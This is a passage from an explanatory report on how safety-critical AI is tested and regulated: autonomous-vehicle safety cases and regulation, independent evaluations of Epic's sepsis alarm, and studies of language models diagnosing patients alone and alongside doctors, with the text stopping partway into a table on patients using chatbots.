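A car that fully satisfies ISO 26262 can still hit someone without malfunctioning, as in Tempe. ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm, including harm from foreseeable misuse. Engineers who follow it find the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, improve the design or restrict where the car drives, and then look for dangerous conditions they had not thought of. They cannot be certain they have found every such condition, so the company has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

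UL 4600 sets out what that argument must contain. Koopman led the drafting of this US standard, which first appeared in 2020 and applies to autonomous products that work without human supervision. It requires a complete safety case, lists many hazards and pitfalls that the case must address, and requires an independent assessment. The company must also choose measurements that will show, once the cars are in service, whether the claims in the case are still true. The standard does not set a pass mark such as a maximum crash rate. A thorough company can adapt it to a new design, but the quality of the result depends on how willing the assessor is to challenge the argument.

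### One branch of a safety case

A full safety case can contain thousands of claims. The following invented branch deals with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within its operational design domain, the car poses no unreasonable risk to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle |
| Argument | The car passes parked vehicles at a speed suited to the surroundings, detects a person as soon as part of the body is visible, and brakes at once. If it does all of this, it will do at least as well as an attentive human driver |
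| Evidence on speed | Driving logs that show the car's speed beside parked vehicles, including near schools |
| Evidence on detection | Track tests with adult and child dummies, by day, at night and in rain |
| Evidence on braking | Measured stopping distances, and an ISO 26262 analysis of the brakes |
| Evidence on the result | Simulated encounters compared with a model of an attentive driver, and the rate of pedestrian injuries on the road |

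An assessor should look for the weakest part of the safety argument. In the Santa Monica collision, that was probably the claim that the car's speed was "suited to the surroundings", and excellent test results for detection and braking would not have made up for it. Engineers need a definition of that phrase that they can test, because without one the claim means little.

Simulations need similar care. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about situations too rare and dangerous to stage, but Waymo ran the test itself, and the result depends on how realistically the simulator reproduces sensors and other people's reactions.

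### The United States relies on reports and recalls

Carmakers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve the vehicles before sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, but none tests how well an automated system drives. In June 2026 the agency proposed removing the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive. It kept the stopping-distance test but said that whether the software brakes at the right moment was a separate question, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

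No federal rule requires a company to follow ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or UL 4600, or to show anyone a safety case. NHTSA proposed a voluntary review programme called AV STEP in the last days of the Biden administration and withdrew it on 26 June 2026. Companies had indicated that few of them would join, and safety advocates had said that a voluntary scheme was too weak. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill still before Congress in mid-2026, would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated vehicles. States can add their own conditions, as California does with its permits.

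Federal oversight therefore comes mostly after release. Since 2021 a standing order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The Trump administration cut some of the reporting requirements in 2025, and NHTSA (2026) has since asked for approval to collect the reports for three more years. If the reports or other evidence reveal a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, the agency can press for a recall and, if necessary, order one.

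Crash reports are good for alerting regulators to problems, and NHTSA's Avride investigation drew on them, but they are poor evidence of how safe a fleet is. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes incident reports, which show that something happened, from studies that also measure how much the cars drove. Infobae reports 797 Waymo crashes in federal records over six months. The federal reporting order counts any physical contact as a crash, and about 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles and objects changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph.

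Companies must report crashes but generally not the miles they drive, and Waymo was the only one for which IIHS could calculate a meaningful crash rate. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the current system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion. A cheap improvement would be to require every operator to report its driverless miles by road type and software version. Regulators could then compare companies and see whether a new release had raised crash rates, at least for common kinds of crash.

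### Britain and the United Nations ask for proof first

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise an automated vehicle before it can legally drive itself on roads in Great Britain. The vehicle must be able to drive safely and lawfully without a person monitoring it. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aims for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than Waymo's benchmark, which is the average driver. Waymo's cars might still meet it, because their injury crash rate is well below that benchmark.

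The Act makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and creates criminal offences for withholding safety information or giving false information. These offences could deter conduct like Cruise's after its San Francisco crash. The government plans to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027, so the authorisation test was not yet in use in late 2026. In June 2025 ministers announced that small commercial pilots could begin in spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

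The United Nations vehicle forum approved two closely related texts on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use the UN's system of approvals, including EU members, Japan and the UK, and a global technical regulation is for countries that don't, such as the United States. The rules require a company to have an audited safety management system, a safety case, credible test methods and monitoring after release (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). An automated system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026).

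Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. More than a fifth of the participating countries would have to object to block it. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. The United States voted for the global technical regulation and is expected to start considering it for national law. It can decline to adopt the regulation if it gives the UN a reason, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

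| | United States | Great Britain | UN Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before release | Company certifies its own equipment; no federal test of driving | Government authorisation | Approval by a national authority, based on audits, tests and a safety case |
| Yardstick for driving | No federal standard | Careful and competent human driver | Competent and careful human driver |
| Check after release | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | Monitoring, investigations and penalties | Monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer |
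| Status in late 2026 | In force; wider legislation pending in mid-2026 | Act passed; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Objection period open until the end of January 2027 |

The American approach lets useful technology onto the road sooner, and without it Waymo would not have hundreds of millions of miles to analyse. But the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates, including from companies with far weaker evidence than Waymo's. Britain and the UN try to find weak safety arguments earlier, but the standard they use is vague. Proposed UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets each manufacturer explain how it defines a competent and careful driver, and does not set a preferred method.

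A manufacturer could build its model of such a driver from crash statistics, reaction times or rules of good driving, and each could produce a different pass mark. Countries in the UN system generally accept one another's approvals, so a lenient reading by one authority could put cars on the roads in many countries. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records the British representative explaining at a UN meeting in January 2026 that the regulation's requirements on the competence of authorities apply only to those that grant approvals.

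## The Epic sepsis alarm in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. More than 1.7 million Americans develop it each year, and at least 350,000 adults with sepsis die in hospital or leave for hospice care, according to *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022). Antibiotics and intravenous fluids work best when given early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4 percent increase in mortality. But the symptoms, such as fever and a high heart rate, can resemble those of other conditions, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Doctors who treat every suspected case will give antibiotics to many people who don't need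 them.

An alarm that identified patients with sepsis a few hours before the staff did would therefore be very useful. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals, released one in 2018 that runs inside those records. The trade magazine Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic had developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

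The Epic Sepsis Model was an advisory system that gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. It took data from the patient's record, including any antibiotics the doctors had ordered, multiplied each item by a fixed weight and converted the total into the score. When the score reached a threshold chosen by the hospital, the system alerted the staff. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

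### The test at Michigan Medicine

Hundreds of hospitals were using the model in 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, published an independent evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code plus signs of inflammation and organ damage that appeared within six hours of each other. Of the stays, 2,552 (6.6 percent) met this definition.

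The researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the score ranked patients. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team found 0.63, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

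Michigan Medicine had set its alert threshold at 6. For every 1,000 hospital stays, the study's counts work out as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The alarm caught 22 of 66 cases, a sensitivity of 33 percent. It went off in 18 percent of stays, and only 22 of those 181 alarms were correct, a positive predictive value of 12 percent. It both missed cases and raised false alarms because many patients with sepsis had low scores and many without it had high ones. Moving the threshold would therefore reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

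The false alarms also reflect the base rate, the share of patients who have sepsis. The alarm went off for only 17 percent of patients without sepsis, but those patients outnumbered patients with sepsis 14 to 1. Even if it had caught all 66 sepsis cases, it would still have raised 159 false alarms, and only 29 percent of its alarms would have been correct. On a ward where 200 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same alarm would catch 66 of the 200 and raise 136 false alarms, so 33 percent of its alarms would be correct.

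An alarm with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. Under the threshold rule, checking a patient with a 12 percent risk is worthwhile if missing sepsis is more than about seven times as bad as a needless check, which it surely is. The missed cases are a more serious failing. Among patients with no alarm, 5.4 percent had sepsis, compared with 6.6 percent of all patients, so a doctor who was reassured by the lack of an alarm would have been overconfident.

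Many of the correct alarms also added little. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis both triggered an alarm and had not received timely antibiotics. That is about 5 patients per 1,000 hospital stays, compared with 181 alarms per 1,000 stays.

### Why Epic's own figures were higher

Part of the gap came from how Epic had labelled which patients had sepsis and when it began. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on those labels predicts when doctors will recognise sepsis, and training doesn't reward it for finding cases they overlook. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients.

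Distribution shift between hospitals also contributed. Michigan Medicine was not among the three health systems that supplied Epic's training data. Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that a later comparison of hospitals found the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Patients with cancer or several illnesses often have abnormal test results for reasons other than sepsis, which probably makes sepsis harder to detect.

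Michigan's result was not unusually poor. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients or hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between sites, so the average is a poor guide to how the model would perform at any one hospital.

### Alarms that echo the doctor

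Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, the model's score rises at the next update, and the doctor gets an alarm about a patient she is already treating. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later, a study of past records will count that alarm as a correct early prediction. Researchers call this label leakage. The alarm can also mislead the doctor, because it looks like independent evidence of sepsis but is partly based on her own decision to order antibiotics.

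In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the model's performance came from predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. In 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, they looked for the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which helps show whether organs are getting enough oxygen). In 85 percent of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers then scored the model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

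| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the predictions that could have told doctors something new, the model did no better than chance.

Leakage explains only part of the fall, because a record also contains less information early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. A shortage of early data could therefore account for about 0.09 of the Epic model's fall of 0.15, and reliance on doctors' actions could account for much of the rest. The timing problem also appeared in two county emergency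 departments in Houston, where the median alarm came 0 minutes before sepsis, according to Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the same model in other workflows had published evidence of better outcomes. Cull and colleagues (2023), for example, found 44 percent lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis after one health system turned on the alerts. Dutta and colleagues consider that result prone to bias. The 2023 study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if no extra patient survives.

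### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaced the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The new labels follow Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own patients, which addresses the shift between sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the revision dealt with earlier concerns, including the use of antibiotics as an input. However, Dutta's team still lists medication administration among the inputs. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

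Wong and colleagues tested the second version of the alarm on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained it. To compare the sites fairly, they used the score threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | Positive predictive value | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
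| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The original version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version beat it at every one. But a threshold that works at one hospital can fail at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60 percent of its sepsis cases.

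By Michigan's figures, about 41 in 1,000 encounters involve sepsis. The new alarm catches 25 of these cases, misses 16 and raises 163 false alarms. That is almost as many false alarms as in the 2021 study, but the alarm now catches three cases in five instead of one in three. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. The new figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30 percent of Michigan's cases, so the alarm caught only about 42 percent of the total.

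Staff at the four health systems could see the alerts, which may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when doctors order cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help make a patient count as a sepsis case. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by hiding the alerts from staff when they ran a retrained copy of the model on 198,494 encounters in 2024 at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area health system. Its AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. The AUROC was no lower when they counted only predictions made before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate test.

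That is far better than the original version's 0.47 at Michigan, and it is good evidence that the new version does more than repeat what doctors already suspect. The fall to 0.75 still matters, because a lactate test was the most common first sign in the Michigan records that doctors suspected sepsis.

The alarm's scores remained poorly calibrated, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent chance of sepsis. The expected calibration error was 5 percentage points, which is larger than the average risk, since only 2.9 percent of encounters involved sepsis. At every threshold, at most half of the alarms were correct. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, 11 percent of alarms were correct and the median warning came 3.4 hours before onset.

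Even that warning may be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they wanted to start antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alarm can therefore sound before a patient meets the definition it was trained on, but after many doctors would have started treatment.

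### Alarm fatigue

Staff who repeatedly check patients and find no sepsis start to ignore the alarm, even when it is right. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the original model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this to workload as well as the model's failings.

Studies that count each patient once understate the burden of false alarms, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and can raise many alarms during one stay. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared per-patient and hourly evaluation in 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, using the second version of the model without local retraining. Counting only each patient's highest score gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about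 6 false alarms for every correct one. Checking each hour's score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alarms for every correct one.

Hospitals often mute further alerts for a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this and found that muting alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour mute, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53. A patient who triggers a false alarm on arrival and develops sepsis six hours later gets no second alert. A better rule might allow a new alert during the muted period if the score rises sharply, though a hospital would have to test that on its own records first.

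### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, has stronger evidence that it helps patients. Its designers trained it on five years of data from three hospitals and adjusted for other illnesses that can resemble sepsis. After feedback from clinicians, they made it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert, which reduces false alarms but gives clinicians less warning time. Clinicians then record on the alert's page whether they think the patient has sepsis.

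TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters at five hospitals, or about one for every 15 encounters. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians evaluated 89 percent of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of those, and that the system's sensitivity was 82 percent. The 38 percent is not directly comparable with the Epic model's positive predictive values, because the clinicians saw the alert before judging whether the patient had sepsis, and automation bias may have led some to agree with it.

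Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours, after adjusting for differences between patients. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* puts the relative reduction at 18.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 9.4 to 27.0 percent. However, the study did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response. Quick confirmation may be more common on well-staffed wards or in patients whose sepsis is easy to recognise, and these patients might have done better even without TREWS. The result is therefore more direct evidence for responding promptly to alerts than for the algorithm itself.

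Few studies of sepsis alarms measure outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of alarms in emergency care, found that only 3 of its 11 studies did so. One was a randomised trial of a machine learning alarm other than Epic's at a hospital in Thailand. In the alarm group, 68 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 percent under standard care. The 2026 validations of the second version of Epic's model measured how well it predicts sepsis, but not whether fewer patients die when hospitals use it.

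## Language models that diagnose, alone and with doctors or patients

Unlike the Epic alarm, which monitors for one disease and outputs a number, a general-purpose language model can suggest almost any diagnosis, and it explains a wrong one as fluently as a right one. Researchers have tested such models working alone, advising doctors and talking directly to patients. The results depend heavily on who makes the final decision, and a model that scores well alone may not help the person using it much.

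### MAI-DxO and the journal cases

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published since 2017. The system starts with two or three sentences, such as a note that a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and has to request all other information. Most earlier tests gave a model the whole case at once.

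A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. If the published case doesn't include a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials it replied "Not Available", which hinted that the request was off track.

In each round, one of the five simulated doctors keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses with a probability for each. Another picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diagnoses. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the others for errors. The panel then asks questions, orders tests or, if its certainty is above a set threshold, gives a final diagnosis.

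The probabilities change by Bayes' rule. Suppose the panel gives an infection 60 percent and a lymphoma 40 percent, and orders a test that is positive in 90 percent of patients with the infection and 20 percent of those with the lymphoma. After a positive result, the probability of the infection is

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.87

A test that came back positive equally often in both diseases would leave the figure at 60 percent, so it would not be worth paying for.

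One patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered which poisons a patient might find in a hospital and asked him about sanitizer before ordering any tests. It reached the right diagnosis for $795.

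| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors without outside resources | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The gap between the doctors and the machine looks larger than it would be in practice. The doctors were generalists from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, who attempted only the 56 most recent cases. The researchers barred them from search engines, language models and other online sources because the published answers are online. A family doctor with such a patient would normally look things up and call a specialist. Even so, the best of the 21 doctors reached only 41 percent accuracy. The models did at least as well on the newest cases as on the older ones, and most of the newest cases appeared after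 the models' training data ended, so memorised answers don't explain the scores.

A bigger limitation is that every patient in the test had a disease notable enough to publish. None was healthy or had something that would clear up by itself, so the test could not measure false alarms. Suppose a system recognises 85 percent of cases of a disease that affects 1 patient in 1,000, and wrongly suggests it for 5 percent of everyone else, a rate chosen only for illustration. Among ordinary patients, it would wrongly suggest the disease about 59 times for each time it was right.

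The panel may also have been overconfident. It was meant to commit to a diagnosis only once it was sure enough, but with no limit on cost, a single panel was wrong in 18 percent of cases. If the threshold was 90 percent certainty, it should have been wrong in no more than about 10 percent.

### Tests on real patients

Real patients have ordinary illnesses and messy records. Brodeur and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians on nearly 80 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Using only what staff had recorded when the patients arrived, the model gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in about two-thirds of cases, and the physicians did so in about half. The gap narrowed as staff added to the records. The model and the physicians all worked from text, without seeing the patients, and nurses and doctors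 had already decided what to write down.

In a 2026 study at the same hospital, the model did that work too. Before an urgent appointment, 100 patients had a text conversation with AMIE, a diagnostic system from Google, while a human supervisor watched. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases. Assessors who did not know the source of each list rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as those of the patients' own doctors, but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cheaper.

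The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. By the 3/T rule used earlier for test hours, 100 conversations without a dangerous one are consistent with a true rate of up to 3 percent. The study therefore supports larger supervised trials more than it supports removing the supervisors.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well doctors catch a language model's errors when they review its suggestions. The 44 participating doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors got the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the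 advice on three of the six cases.

Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first choice was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the flawed advice elsewhere did not affect those cases, the whole loss came from the other three, where first-choice accuracy must have fallen by about 29 points, to roughly 62 percent. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, suggests several reasons doctors might defer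 to a model, including a feeling that responsibility is shared and the temptation to leave the thinking to it.

The trial was small, and a good model is wrong in far fewer than half of cases. At a loss of 29 points per flawed case, a model that erred 5 percent of the time would lower doctors' overall accuracy by about 1.5 points. Sound advice in the other cases could easily make up for that, but the trial can't show whether it would because it had no group working without the model. It does show that 20 hours of training did not protect doctors from bad advice.

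The form of the advice also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone, and the rest saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats, with its mistakes left in.

| Format of the advice | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
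|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses were the most likely to adopt the model's first choice when it was wrong, even though such lists seem like the most honest way to express doubt and medical students learn to think in them. The researchers suggest that a list of five feels complete, so the reader stops looking for a sixth. Step-by-step reasoning gives only one answer but shows the argument for it, so a specialist can spot the weak step.

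The last column depends on very few cases. An accuracy of 80 percent on 20 cases means the model was wrong in only four, and the figure for the ranked list comes from seven. Most radiologists may have got some of those wrong anyway. The model was also more accurate in the step-by-step format, which accounts for part of the gain. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

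A warning attached to each suggestion may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, describes a trial in which 72 trained doctors received advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a score and a traffic light. The traffic light showed the average rating that three language models from different families had given the advice. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

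The traffic light's value as a safeguard depends on whether the second model errs independently of ChatGPT. Researchers had planted these errors, so the second model, which had never seen the altered advice, could easily disagree with it. But an error that ChatGPT makes by itself may come from a gap in the medical literature on which all the models trained. The second model could then agree with the error, and the doctor would see a green light beside it.

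### An assistant that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the clinician decides first and the model then checks the decision, which reverses the usual order. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and works without a doctor in the room. Whenever the officer finishes a part of the patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends the text to GPT-4o. The tool then shows a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for advice the officer may open, or a red pop-up for a safety problem. The officer must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing but can reject it.

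Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest. She said she would have missed it "on any other day" and credited the tool. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Penda first compared officers with and without the tool in early 2025, by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the officers at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes 39,849 visits to these clinics. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used the tool. Officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The study's figures imply that about 29 percent of visits had a diagnostic error with the tool, compared with 35 percent without it, and that about 49 percent had a treatment error, compared with 57 percent.

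There are reasons to discount these gains somewhat. The raters saw only the written record, and the tool prompts officers to write more. By the end of the study their notes were about a fifth longer, and fuller notes can make the same care look better. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its staff were co-authors.

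Penda's patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60 percent of patients had no follow-up data.

A randomised trial then made patient outcomes its main measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), followed more than 9,000 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the AI tool and 2.0 percent of the other patients. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the 95 percent confidence interval ranged from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

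The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the AI group and 9 percent of the other group. If the AI group had more patients at clinics where treatment fails more often, the raw percentages make the tool look worse than it is. The tool's estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients.

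Officers with the tool could make fewer errors on paper without a clear change in patient outcomes, since about 98 percent of patients had no treatment failure with or without it. Most people who visit a primary care clinic have an illness that passes, so a wrong diagnosis often does no harm within two weeks. Missed high blood pressure might do harm years later, but officers with the tool did not diagnose more cases of it. Measuring an effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

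The trial also found that officers often failed to act on good advice, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officers' decision whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases.

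Patients can die when clinicians don't see or act on a tool's alerts. In the first weeks of the earlier study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool issued several red alerts recommending oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the officer had seen them, because the pop-ups did not yet appear reliably. The tool had also flagged a young adult with chest pain who died in the comparison group, where the software ran with its alerts hidden.

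Penda got officers to ignore fewer alerts by coaching them and showing them how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent, while it stayed at about 40 percent in the group without the tool, where alerts were recorded but hidden. The trial used no such incentives, which may have weakened the tool's effect. But ranking staff by how rarely they overrule the software is risky, because about 4 percent of the reviewed alerts gave unsafe or inappropriate advice, and an officer under pressure to clear every red alert has less reason to question that advice.

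A green tick can reassure officers too much. The doctors who rated the records found diagnostic errors in 46 percent of visits that ended with a red flag on the diagnosis, 35 percent of those with a yellow one and 21 percent of those with a green one. The colours therefore track the error rate, but an officer who takes a green tick to mean that the diagnosis is right will be wrong about one time in five, by the raters' standard. A silent sepsis alarm can have the same effect on staff.

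### When the patient asks

People at home can't check an answer against a medical record or with a colleague. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what level of care to seek, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source. The University of Oxford, in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), calls it the largest user study of its kind.

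| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
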